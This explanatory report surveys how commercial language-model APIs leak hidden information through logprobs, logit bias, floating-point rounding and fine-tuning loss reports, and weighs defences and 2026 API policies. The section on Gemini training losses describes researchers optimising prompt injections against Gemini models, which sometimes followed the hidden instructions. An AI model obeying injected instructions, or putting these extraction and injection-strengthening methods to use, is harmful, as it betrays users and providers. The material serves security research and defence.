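Logprobs can also reveal how precisely a company's servers compute, which depends on the format they store numbers in. Near 1, neighboring values are about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32 and about 0.008 apart in the 16-bit format BF16, which saves memory and time. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026) that 20 logprobs from one position are usually enough to identify the format.

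The method works because softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit. If the logits all lie on a coarse grid, the logprobs lie on the same grid, shifted by that constant. In one of the researchers' examples, the logprobs −1.012399 and −2.371774 differ by 1.359375, which is exactly 87/64. The logits were 2.125 and 0.765625, both of which BF16 can represent. If a single shift places all 20 logprobs on the grid of a coarse format, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

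*Precision extraction* covers ten commercial models, with 100 prompts for each. The results suggested that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo used FP32, and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions used BF16. Two Gemini 2.0 models also appeared to use FP32. For each model, at least 97% of the prompts pointed to the same number format.

The BF16 findings are stronger than the FP32 ones because the method defaults to FP32 whenever no coarser grid fits, and extra arithmetic on the logits before softmax could hide a coarse grid. Gemini's FP32 result might therefore mean only that Google's servers rescale the logits. The result also applies only to the logits, since a model can use different formats in different layers.

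The researchers call this a relatively minor leak and think an attacker gains little from it. It gives customers another way to notice that a provider has switched to lower-precision arithmetic without telling them.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues used a model's output space to identify it. But anyone who has extracted the space can make up new logprobs that lie in it, so logprobs in the space may not have come from that model. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described a second constraint that is much harder to imitate.

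The normalisation layer gives every list of numbers the same magnitude, so its results lie on the surface of a sphere with D dimensions. The model then stretches, rotates and shifts them to produce the logits, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in many dimensions. Each model has its own ellipsoid. Someone who knows it can check whether a complete set of logprobs from a single position lies on it, without knowing the prompt or most of the model's weights.

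The researchers tested this on four open models of different origins. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' output spaces, which defeats the older check. The adjusted outputs were still closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

As far as the researchers know, someone without the weights would have to find the ellipse before they could forge an output. This requires about D²/2 complete outputs, where D is the model's hidden size, whereas finding the output space takes only about D. If the API returns only a few logprobs at a time, the number of requests grows by another factor of D. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and $16 million for a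 model with a hidden size of 8,192 priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The time needed to fit the ellipse to the data grows with the sixth power of D. The researchers managed it for a model with a hidden size of 64. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, they estimated that it would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn that this is a rough extrapolation.

One proposed use is for a company to give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied producing it, the third party could check the answer's logprobs against the ellipse. The scheme needs an API that returns logprobs, and any change to the model or its outputs destroys the signature. A forger could also reuse genuine outputs in a new order. The scheme is much less secure than real cryptography, because the work needed for an attack grows only as a power of D, and nobody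 has ruled out a faster attack.

The high cost of finding the ellipse also protects the output matrix. Knowing the ellipse would narrow the unknown matrix G down to a rotation or reflection, but finding it is currently infeasible for a large model.

### The offset that probabilities hide

Softmax removes any offset common to all the logits, so probabilities can't reveal it. In exact arithmetic, logit bias can't reveal it either, because which token has the highest logit depends only on the differences between logits. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) showed that rounding can expose the offset.

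The gap between adjacent floating-point numbers grows with their size. In FP32, it is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and twice that just above. When a server adds a customer's bias to a logit, it rounds the sum to the nearest number it can store, so the rounding error depends on the logit's size. If two tokens are almost tied, this error can decide which one the model picks. For example, logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875, but with certain biases the two pairs yield different tokens.

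An attacker needs no logprobs for this, only the chosen tokens, but the API has to accept logit biases and always pick the highest-scoring token. The server has to add each bias in a single rounded step, and the logits have to stay identical when the attacker repeats a request. The attacker also has to know roughly what range the logits fall in.

Chen and Gong tested 11 open models from seven families, with 14 million to 4 billion parameters, on 64 inputs each. The basic method assumes that the logits lie in a certain range. They did for 504 of the 704 inputs, and the method recovered their exact values every time. Of the other 200 inputs, it gave wrong answers for 103 and no answer for 97. A version that searched several ranges recovered the logits for 632 of the 704 inputs from saved scores and gave no wrong answers. It also worked on all 128 inputs for Qwen3-0.6B in each of three widely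 used programs for running models (vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp), with about 120 requests per input.

They did not test any commercial service, and the stable logits they need may be hard to get from one. When they changed how many requests two small models processed at once, the logits shifted very slightly, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed. A busy provider has little reason to keep such conditions fixed. Chauvin and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's logprobs for the same one-letter prompt fluctuate over two weeks.

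Unlike hidden size or number format, the offset depends on the input. It is the average of all the logits, so it is a linear readout of the hidden state. But it may add little information beyond what is in the other logits. On a model with only 260,000 parameters, Chen and Gong learned how the offset related to the differences between logits, then predicted it for new inputs from those differences alone. The typical error was less than a millionth, compared with about 1 for always guessing the average offset.

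The offset was more useful for completing the output matrix. Adding the same list of numbers to every row of W changes only the offset, so probabilities can't reveal that part of the matrix. With the offset, Chen and Gong recovered the tiny model's whole output matrix from chosen tokens alone, again up to an unknown G. The matrix has only 512 rows and 64 columns, but recovering it took at least 1.37 million token choices.

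The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias, which removes the offset before rounding. Chen and Gong compared copies of the same scores that differed only in their offset. The copies produced different tokens in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons with the usual order of operations, and in none with the fix. Subtracting the largest logit after adding the bias left all 2,578 differences in place. The fix changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases, but it changed some when the biases were tuned to give two tokens almost equal scores. Chen and Gong were preparing to report the problem to the developers of the three programs.

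### What these facts are worth to an attacker

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer. The hidden size and number format are even less useful than that layer to someone testing prompts against a safeguard.

Knowing the output matrix can reduce the number of API calls needed to read each hidden state. Finlayson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that getting one complete set of logprobs from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would take at least 20,000 calls. Someone who already knew the output space would need only about 800, because the remaining logprobs can be calculated from the first few thousand. Finding the output space would cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, but one person could do it and share the result. Even 800 calls is a lot for a single token position. The estimate also assumes an API that allows logprobs and logit bias together,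 as OpenAI's did before March 2024.

Extracting layers before the final one is much harder. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending their attack to a second layer. Their method relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, whereas earlier layers contain nonlinear operations.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the obstacle is missing information, which a better method couldn't supply. In a small artificial network with a hidden size of 64, Khilar changed the part of a layer's weights that the inputs never used, including 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in one weight matrix. The outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, so an outsider couldn't have recovered that part of the weights from them. So much of the matrix was free to change because the inputs varied in only 8 of the 64 dimensions. A real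 model may use far more of its weights, and Khilar leaves open a general proof for realistic models.

Others have since recovered deeper parts of transformers, but only in the laboratory. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting and has no immediate practical implications. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a complete transformer block, which combines attention with a second set of weights called a feed-forward network. Their largest block had about a million parameters and a hidden size of 256. On new inputs, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8% in BF16 and by far less in more precise formats.

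Zheng and colleagues worked with artificial blocks under much easier conditions than an API customer faces. They could feed any list of numbers into the block, while a customer can only send tokens, and they saw the block's output directly, with no further layers, output matrix or softmax in between. They describe a November 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that handles several layers at once. It too worked only on small artificial models, and it requires the final hidden state at every position, computed in 128-bit arithmetic. Neither method applies to a commercial API, where the last layer is still the only one anyone has been shown to extract.

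## Withholding, rounding and adding noise to scores

All the leaks in the last two sections depend on numbers a provider returns or settings it offers, so the provider can close many of them by changing its API, without changing the model. But customers use the same numbers and settings for ordinary work, and some of the obvious restrictions only slow extraction.

A defence may also protect a model's fixed properties but not its hidden states, or the reverse. An outsider can estimate fixed properties, such as the hidden size and the output matrix W, from thousands of different prompts, but a probe-like signal requires the hidden state for one particular prompt. The 2024 papers mostly covered how to protect the fixed properties, though much of their arithmetic also applies to a single hidden state.

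### Returning fewer logprobs

The mildest restriction is a cap on the number of logprobs per token, such as the limit of 20 that OpenAI listed in autumn 2026. Under this cap, an outsider gets far less than a whole hidden state. Most customers lose little, since they usually want to know how close the most likely alternatives were to the chosen token in probability.

The cap is much weaker if the API also offers logit bias, because a customer can then influence which tokens appear in the top few. Carlini and colleagues measured how precisely an outsider could recover logits from APIs that offer logit bias and return five logprobs, one, or none. They expressed precision as the number of bits (binary digits) on which the recovered logits agree with the true ones, so each extra bit halves the error.

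| What the API returns | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs, best method | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five logprobs, alternative method | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| One logprob, with only two bias values allowed | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| No logprobs, simplest method | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| No logprobs, improved method | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| No logprobs, best method | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The alternative method for five logprobs should have needed the fewest requests, at 0.2 per logit. It needed more in practice because small errors in the returned numbers grew during the calculation, and the researchers had to repeat requests.

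The best method without logprobs needed about 15 times as many requests as the best method with them, and its results were five bits less precise. At the rates in the table, recovering the 4,600 or so logprobs that determine one hidden state of GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 1,150 requests if the API returns five logprobs and about 17,000 if it returns none. Both are a lot of requests for one token position, but only the second is likely to deter someone with a modest budget.

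Carlini and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of replies an attacker would need per logit. OpenAI let customers bias at most 300 tokens at once, so a reply containing only a token could distinguish about 300 outcomes, which is log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. If a logit can lie anywhere in a range of 100, finding it to 18 binary places takes log₂ 100 + 18, or 24.6 bits. An attacker therefore needs at least three replies per logit, and the best method needed 3.7. The calculation assumes that logits are spread evenly over the range. Real logits probably cluster, and a method that exploited this might need fewer replies.

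Finlayson and colleagues call the removal of logprobs "theoretically insufficient" for this reason. They estimate that finding the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with the simplest method costs $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without. They thought OpenAI was relying on this higher cost when it responded to Carlini and colleagues. The cost is a weak barrier in the long run, because only one person has to pay it.

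Research on older classifiers had already shown that many yes-or-no answers can substitute for a hidden score. Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether an example was in a model's training data. Early methods relied on the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for examples it was trained on, so some proposed defences hid or distorted the confidence scores. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted labels. They tested how reliably a label stayed the same when they made small changes to the example, and did about as well as methods that used the confidence scores. Hiding the scores had increased the number of requests needed, but it hadn't removed the difference in how the model responded to examples from its training data and other examples.

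Removing logprobs also hurts honest customers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents says they had to stop when they moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted logprobs as a cheap measure of confidence in classification labels. Asking a model in words how confident it is doesn't give the same number. Without logprobs, customers also lose the cheapest known test for unannounced changes to a model.

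### Restricting logit bias

Removing logit bias is the more effective step. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full set of scores from an API that didn't offer logit bias, even if it still returned the top few logprobs. But removing it would take away a feature that customers use to keep a model's output within a required format, ban unwanted tokens, and shift a model's scores in ways that imitate fine-tuning.

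As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggest that the provider replace logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not produce. Customers could then ban a token but not make it slightly more or less likely. The researchers argue that this would stop their extraction. They also warn that unrestricted control over the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, could reveal logits too.

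A provider can also offer both logit bias and log probabilities but forbid using them in the same request. Carlini and colleagues found that extraction cost about a tenth as much with both as with logit bias alone, so the rule would make extraction more expensive but not prevent it. Few tasks need both at once, so the rule would have little effect on honest users.

OpenAI had made a similar change before. Until 2023, a customer could get logprobs for the prompt's own tokens by combining logprobs with echo, a setting that repeated the prompt in the reply. OpenAI then banned the combination but allowed each setting separately. This was a significant loss for anyone interested in probe-like signals, because those logprobs reflected the model's final hidden states as it read the prompt.

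A limit on the number of biased requests for each prompt would target the extraction more directly. If each reply contains five logprobs, an outsider needs at least D/5 replies to collect D of them, so a provider could stop just short of that number. For a hidden size of 4,096, the limit would be 819 requests. Carlini and colleagues point out several problems:

- The limit can't depend on the model's real hidden size, because anyone who discovered the limit could then calculate D.
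- The provider has to keep a record of every customer's requests.
- One person can open many accounts. To catch this, the provider has to pool the records of all its customers, which is a privacy risk.

The provider would also have to decide when two slightly different prompts count as the same one.

The last option of this kind is to leave the API unchanged and look for suspicious patterns of use. Security researchers have proposed such detectors for earlier attempts to copy models and for attacks on image classifiers, but others have often found ways to evade them. Carlini and colleagues conclude that reliably detecting their method would require a better detector than any that exists. Detection has the advantage that ordinary customers would notice nothing unless the system flagged them by mistake.

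### Rounding

A provider can also return every score but make it less precise. Rounding to the nearest multiple of s leaves an error of at most s/2. If an API rounds logprobs to the nearest 0.1, each is off by at most 0.05, and the corresponding probability by at most about 5%. The difference between two logprobs, which reveals the hidden state, is off by at most 0.1.

In Dong's restaurant example, the logprobs for "Neutral", "Positive" and "Negative" were −0.0214, −4.8219 and −5.6293. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, they become 0.0, −4.8 and −5.6. The difference between the last two hardly changes, from 0.807 to 0.8. This rounding would make little difference to a customer sorting restaurant reviews or to an outsider studying the hidden state.

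Rounding probabilities destroys much more information. To two decimal places, the same three probabilities become 0.98, 0.01 and 0.00. The score for "Negative" is now zero, so the log-ratio between "Positive" and "Negative" can't be computed. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at most 200 tokens can have a probability of 0.005 or more, and all the others round to zero. Even an API that returned probabilities for the whole vocabulary would give far fewer usable log-ratios than the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. Logit bias would weaken this protection too, since it can raise an unlikely token's probability above the threshold.

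In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested whether rounding probabilities would stop them from copying classifiers of the kind companies had begun to offer as online services. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to three or two made the copies worse, though still much better than copies made from labels alone. These classifiers were much simpler than language models and chose among a handful of classes, so most probabilities were large enough not to round to zero. A language model spreads its probability over a hundred thousand tokens, so the same rounding would remove far more information.

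Repeating a request doesn't reduce the rounding error if the underlying score stays exactly the same. In real services, the score sometimes changes between identical requests, as GPT-4.1's fluctuating logprobs showed. When a score moves back and forth across a rounding boundary, averaging the rounded values recovers some of the lost detail.

Some commercial models already produce rounded logits. The logits of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to be in BF16, a format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Logits in that range are therefore off by up to 0.0625, more than the 0.05 maximum error from rounding to the nearest 0.1.

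Carlini and colleagues tested whether quantising a model's weights, which means storing them with fewer bits, would interfere with extraction. They recovered the same hidden size from Llama 7B, an open model, at its default 16 bits and at 8 and 4 bits, with the same number of requests each time. The result makes sense, because quantising the weights doesn't remove the softmax bottleneck.

### Adding noise

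Noise can be easier to remove than a rounding error. Suppose that a server adds a new random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 every time it returns a score. The average of n readings of the same score has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, so 100 readings reduce the error to 0.01 and 10,000 to 0.001. A client can therefore still get precise scores by making more queries.

The server can prevent someone from averaging out the noise over repeated queries by adding the same error each time it receives the same prompt. Fixed noise protects the hidden state for one prompt better than it protects the output matrix, because someone estimating the matrix can use many prompts, each with its own error.

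Carlini and colleagues ran preliminary experiments with fixed noise. They took the logits they had already recovered from ada, babbage and the open model GPT-2, added random errors of various sizes, and recalculated the output matrix. They compared the result with the true matrix for GPT-2, and with the matrix they had extracted without noise for ada and babbage. They say that more noise makes extraction harder but also makes the model's outputs less useful. However, they measured only the error in the extracted matrix, not how much noise customers would tolerate or whether that amount would be enough to prevent extraction.

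Adding noise to the logits can change the model's output. In the earlier example from Jurafsky and Martin, the next word was "all" with a probability of 0.44 or "the" with 0.33, so their logits differ by 0.29. If the server adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each logit, "the" overtakes "all" about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens about a third of the time, and a model that always picks the highest-scoring token would often write a different sentence.

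The provider could add noise only to the scores it returns, after the model has chosen its token, so that the text stays the same. But this noise wouldn't affect the methods in the table that need no logprobs, because they use only the chosen tokens. To hinder those methods too, the provider would have to add the noise before the model chooses its token, which would change some of the text.

Finlayson and colleagues found accidental noise in the scores they collected from gpt-3.5-turbo. The same request could produce several slightly different sets of scores, possibly because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. They estimated that four such versions would raise the number of requests needed for a full set of scores from 25,000 to 133,000, and the cost of finding the output space from $512 to $2,724. The noise didn't stop them, because there were only a few versions and they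 could tell from the returned scores which one had produced each reply.

### Changing the output layer

The defences described so far leave the softmax bottleneck in place. A provider could remove it by redesigning the output layer. Carlini and colleagues consider splitting that layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the parts and an intermediate list of numbers at least as long as the vocabulary.

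The drawback is that the second half would need at least V² weights, where V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000, that is more than 16 billion weights, compared with about 2 billion in the output matrix of Llama 3.1 405B. A small model would have more weights in its last step than in all the earlier steps combined.

Finlayson and colleagues prefer architectures without the bottleneck, and cite examples that process text as bytes instead of tokens. There are only 256 possible bytes, so V is smaller than D and the outputs can fill the whole space. An outsider therefore can't find D from the point where the rank of the outputs stops growing. Such a model would also avoid some problems caused by splitting text into tokens, but the company has to train it from scratch, which makes this the most expensive of the defences.

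A byte-based model would also reveal less of each hidden state. With 256 possible outputs, one position gives at most 255 log-ratios, however many numbers the hidden state contains. Those 255 could still help predict a property that a probe reads, but neither of the 2024 papers tested this.

Disguising the hidden size of an existing model takes less work. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output matrix of GPT-2 Small and appended random numbers to each final hidden state. The new columns were at right angles to the original ones and small enough to have almost no effect on the model's predictions. Someone measuring the hidden size would find 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

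This misleads a competitor about the model's width, but it should do little to conceal the hidden state. The original 768 numbers still determine most of the variation in the logits, and the added ones contribute only a little noise. A defence can therefore fully protect a fixed fact about the model, such as its width, while barely affecting the kind of signal a probe reads.

### Who returned logprobs in late 2026

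OpenAI's general reference page for its chat API still listed both features in autumn 2026, with logit biases between −100 and 100, but the company's strongest models supported much less.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support logprobs or custom values for temperature and top_p, two settings that control sampling. The entry for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, doesn't mention logprobs.

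In the GPT-6 family, access to logprobs depends on whether the model uses reasoning, the text it generates for itself before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide updated after 26 October 2026, tells developers to remove logprobs from any request unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models return no logprobs. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models still return logprobs when they answer without reasoning.

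User reports suggest logprob support was already unreliable in the previous generation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an undated forum thread about GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, one user turned reasoning off and tested four models. GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per token. The other three returned only one, and requesting more caused a server error. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. The thread also quotes an API message saying that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models", which shows that the restriction is deliberate in some cases, but the server errors look more like faults.

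OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction in either document, so it can't be counted as a security measure, unlike the API changes of March 2024. Whatever the reason, the restriction prevents outsiders from using the most direct method of obtaining GPT-6 Astra's final hidden state.

The position on logit bias is less clear. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 doesn't include it among the settings to remove. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists both logprobs and logit bias as unsupported with reasoning models, in undated documentation from the GPT-5 generation, which began in August 2025. In the undated thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reports that gpt-5-chat-latest, a model from that generation without reasoning, accepted logit bias but rejected logprobs. Logit bias matters more for extraction. Carlini and colleagues had anticipated this combination as a possible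 future restriction, and the last three rows of their table cover it. OpenAI scheduled gpt-5-chat-latest to shut down on 23 July 2026.

Google promoted logprobs for Gemini in Dong's guide in July 2025. Their availability can depend on the interface as well as the model. In another undated forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user's request for logprobs failed on the interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's API run on Gemini. The user was told that this interface did not support them yet, which suggests that Google had not finished adding support, rather than that it had withdrawn it.

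OpenAI still offers customers one kind of safety score. Its reference page describes an option to run a separate moderation model on the request and the answer, in either "score" or "block" mode. That score contains nothing from the hidden states of the model that writes the answer.

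## Training losses returned by fine-tuning services

A company that stops returning logprobs may still report training losses, which are calculated from logprobs. Several providers fine-tune private copies of their closed models on customers' examples, and they report the loss during each job so that the customer can see whether the training is working.

### How a loss relates to logprobs

The customer uploads prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. Google's *Fine-tuning tutorial*, written for Gemini 1.5 Flash, teaches the model to name the next number, with pairs such as "twenty two" and "twenty three". For each pair, the model computes the probability of every token in the target answer, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The service then adjusts the weights to make those tokens more likely.

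The learning rate controls how far the weights move in each adjustment, and the batch size sets how many examples the model processes before each adjustment.

The standard loss for one example is

L = −Σ_t ln p(y_t)

where y_t is the target token at position t. This is just the sum of the target tokens' logprobs with the sign reversed. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The negative logprobs are 0.693, 1.609 and 2.303, so the summed loss is 4.61 and the mean per token is 1.54. Anyone who sees the sum can work backwards to the probability of the whole answer, which is exp(−4.61), or 1%. They can't tell which tokens were unlikely, because probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 would give the same loss.

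A loss is therefore less detailed than a list of logprobs, but it has the advantage for an attacker of covering any answer the customer supplies, however unlikely. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would probably not appear in a list of the top 20 logprobs, but it adds 11.5 to the loss.

### What Gemini's losses revealed

Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fun-tuning* that the returned training loss could help an attacker. They studied the fine-tuning service for Google's Gemini models and classed it as grey-box access.

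Training normally changes the model, so the reported losses come from a copy that becomes less and less like the original. The researchers found that they could run jobs that left the model almost unchanged. The losses from those jobs closely approximated the losses of the model Google sold to other customers.

Google didn't document how it calculated the loss, so they compared it with the average logprobs that another Google service, Vertex AI, returned for the same answers. They assumed that both services ran the same model. The results suggested that

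reported loss = K(x) − Σ_t ln p(y_t)

where K(x) is an unknown amount that depends on the prompt x. One possible explanation is that Google also counted the prompt's own tokens. On ten open-ended questions, the match between reported losses and logprobs became almost perfect as the answers got longer.

In one example, they asked the model to repeat the words "quick brown fox". The loss was 16.08 when the target answer was correct and 41.72 when its first word was "Ham" instead. If the formula holds, the model gave the second answer a probability more than a hundred billion times lower. The correct answer should have been close to certain, so most of the 16.08 probably came from K(x).

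Because of that unknown term, the loss is a noisy measure of how likely a prompt is to produce a short answer. If two versions of a prompt have different values of K(x), the one with the lower loss isn't necessarily more likely to produce the answer. The researchers tested this with three trivia questions, including one about Scooby-Doo's breed. They compared ten slightly different versions of a question at a time and repeated the comparison 100 times. The version with the lowest loss was usually among the top few by logprobs, but not always the best.

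They then used the losses to guide an automated search for text that would strengthen a prompt injection. They tested this on 40 injections from Meta's security benchmark PurpleLlama, with GPT-4o judging whether each attack had worked. Their criteria were stricter than the benchmark's because they counted an attack as failed if Gemini followed the hidden instruction but also alerted the user to it.

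The control was the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Target model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5 | 61.3 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5 | 43.8 | 65.3 |

The headline figures of 65% and 82% overstate what the losses contributed, which is why the control matters. Many of the injections worked unchanged, and random changes made more of them work. Part of the gain from random changes presumably came from repeated attempts, since the researchers kept the best version of each injection that a search produced. The losses added about 21 percentage points on each model, which is slightly more than half of the total improvement and well above the variation of about 4 points between repeated scorings.

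The losses also helped less against models other than the one that produced them. Text developed using losses from Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in 89.0% of attempts against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but text from the random control succeeded in 85.5%. The newer model may have been more inclined to follow instructions, including hidden ones. Injections that tried to send users to a fake password-reset page had the lowest success rate, about 10% to 20%.

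The attacks were also slow. A single fine-tuning job took roughly 10 minutes for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 40 minutes for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so each attack took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Google charged nothing for the jobs, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

Google had earlier reported more reassuring results. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google tested an automated attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash with internal access and 15 million queries, and the attack succeeded in at most 9% of cases. The two results are hard to compare because Google looked for text that would work in many situations and make the model disclose sensitive information, while the outside researchers tailored their text to each case.

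### Google's fix

The researchers told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. It set a minimum learning rate and required batches of at least four examples. According to Google, attackers could then "no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs".

The minimum learning rate forces each job to change the model noticeably, so the losses reflect the original model less as training proceeds.

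When a service requires a minimum batch size and returns the average loss, the customer sees one number that depends on several examples. Suppose four examples have losses of 4.61, 9.20, 15.39 and 6.80, which average 9.00. If the first falls by 1, the average falls by a quarter as much, to 8.75. A fall of 1 in any of the other three would have the same effect on the average. If one loss falls while another rises by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

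Averaging obscures the signal but doesn't remove it, because every example still affects the result. The published attack results predate the change, so they don't show how much useful information remained.

### The cost to honest customers

Labunets and colleagues argue that useful training metrics fundamentally conflict with security. Developers need detailed losses to see whether training is working, and control over the settings because the best values depend on their data. A small learning rate, for example, often makes training more stable. The researchers thought restricting the settings was "unlikely to work" as a general defence because it would make the service worse for ordinary customers.

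They were also sceptical of the alternatives. Shuffling the examples differently for every job would make the losses harder to interpret, but they didn't expect it to stop an attack. Providers already scan uploaded data for harmful material, but earlier research had shown that customers can disguise it. The attack jobs looked no different from legitimate ones.

Google restricted the settings anyway, and the change affected ordinary uses. The researchers list the new minimum learning rate as 0.001. The example in Google's tutorial meets that minimum exactly, but its batch size of two was no longer allowed. In the Google forum post *Fine-tuning gemini-1.5-flash*, the developer Al_Shayda describes training on 350 questions and answers with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the later minimum, and nothing in the post suggests an attack.

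The argument that developers' needs conflict with security is weaker for the loss itself. Al_Shayda used batches of four and watched the loss fall from 229 to 65. Developers mostly need that kind of trend, and an average over a batch shows it well enough. The loss on a single example has legitimate uses, such as finding a mislabelled answer, but fewer customers depend on it. The fix therefore supports the argument about the learning rate more than the argument about metrics, because Google kept reporting losses while making them much less useful to an attacker.

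The Gemini API stopped supporting fine-tuning about a month after the fix, so it is unknown how much developers would have minded the fix in the long run. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) states that the last model to support fine-tuning, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, was withdrawn in May 2025. Google continued to offer fine-tuning on Vertex AI and planned to bring it back to the Gemini API. It did not present the withdrawal as a security measure.

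### What other services report

OpenAI's service reports a loss and an accuracy, which is the share of target tokens that the model ranks first. The official documentation is sparse, so researchers worked out the definitions by experiment and published them in a LessWrong post, *openai finetuning metrics what is going on with the loss*. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer with the name of a colour, which is a single token, and found that OpenAI averaged over three tokens, including two hidden ones that the model predicted almost perfectly.

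This makes the model look better than it is. If it gets the colour wrong, its accuracy is still 67%, because two of the three tokens are right. A model that guesses between two equally likely colours averages 83%. The loss shrinks in the same way. If the rule also holds for longer answers, which the group did not test, the three-token answer from earlier would have a reported loss of 4.61/5, or 0.92, instead of 1.54.

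The hidden tokens don't protect anything, because anyone who knows about them can correct for them. Averaging the losses over each batch hides more. The group's curves fluctuated because each batch contained about eight examples, but they were clear enough to confirm how OpenAI calculated the metrics, which is further evidence that honest customers can manage with batch averages.

Accuracy reveals less than loss. If the probability of a target token rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the loss falls by 4.6, but the accuracy stays the same unless the token becomes the most probable one. A provider that reported only accuracy would therefore hide most gradual progress, but developers would not see it either.

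Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's enterprise service, lists a total loss, a token accuracy and the number of tokens predicted at each training step. Customers can get the same three figures for a validation set, which the model doesn't train on. The list of metrics refers to Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer models may differ. Customers can choose the number of passes through the data, a multiplier for the learning rate and the size of the adapter, the small set of extra weights that the service trains. The guide doesn't list a setting for batch size. Oracle also tells customers to check accuracy and loss once training ends, in *Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning a Model in Generative AI*.

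In April 2025, Labunets and colleagues compared the settings on four fine-tuning services: Google's two, OpenAI's, and Amazon's for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They concluded that services other than the Gemini API might also have been at risk, but they demonstrated the attack only on Gemini. For reasons they don't know, OpenAI had raised its minimum learning rate around January 2025, while they were testing its GPT-4 models and before they had reported anything to the company.

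### Which closed models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July the company also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

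Even those customers have few models to choose from. One of them wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reward-based training only for o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest version of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, to shut down on 23 October 2026. That probably leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are several generations behind GPT-6. OpenAI's notice does not mention security, but closing the fine-tuning platform will remove this channel for its self-serve customers.

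Google, by contrast, has extended fine-tuning to newer models. In the spring of 2026, a customer asked in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* how to replace a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro model, because no Gemini 3 model supported tuning yet. By the middle of the year, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) covered running fine-tuned Gemini 3 models. The examples in Google Cloud's tuning guide use Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released on 19 May 2026. That model was no longer Google's newest by November, when the company was also selling Gemini 4 Neon.

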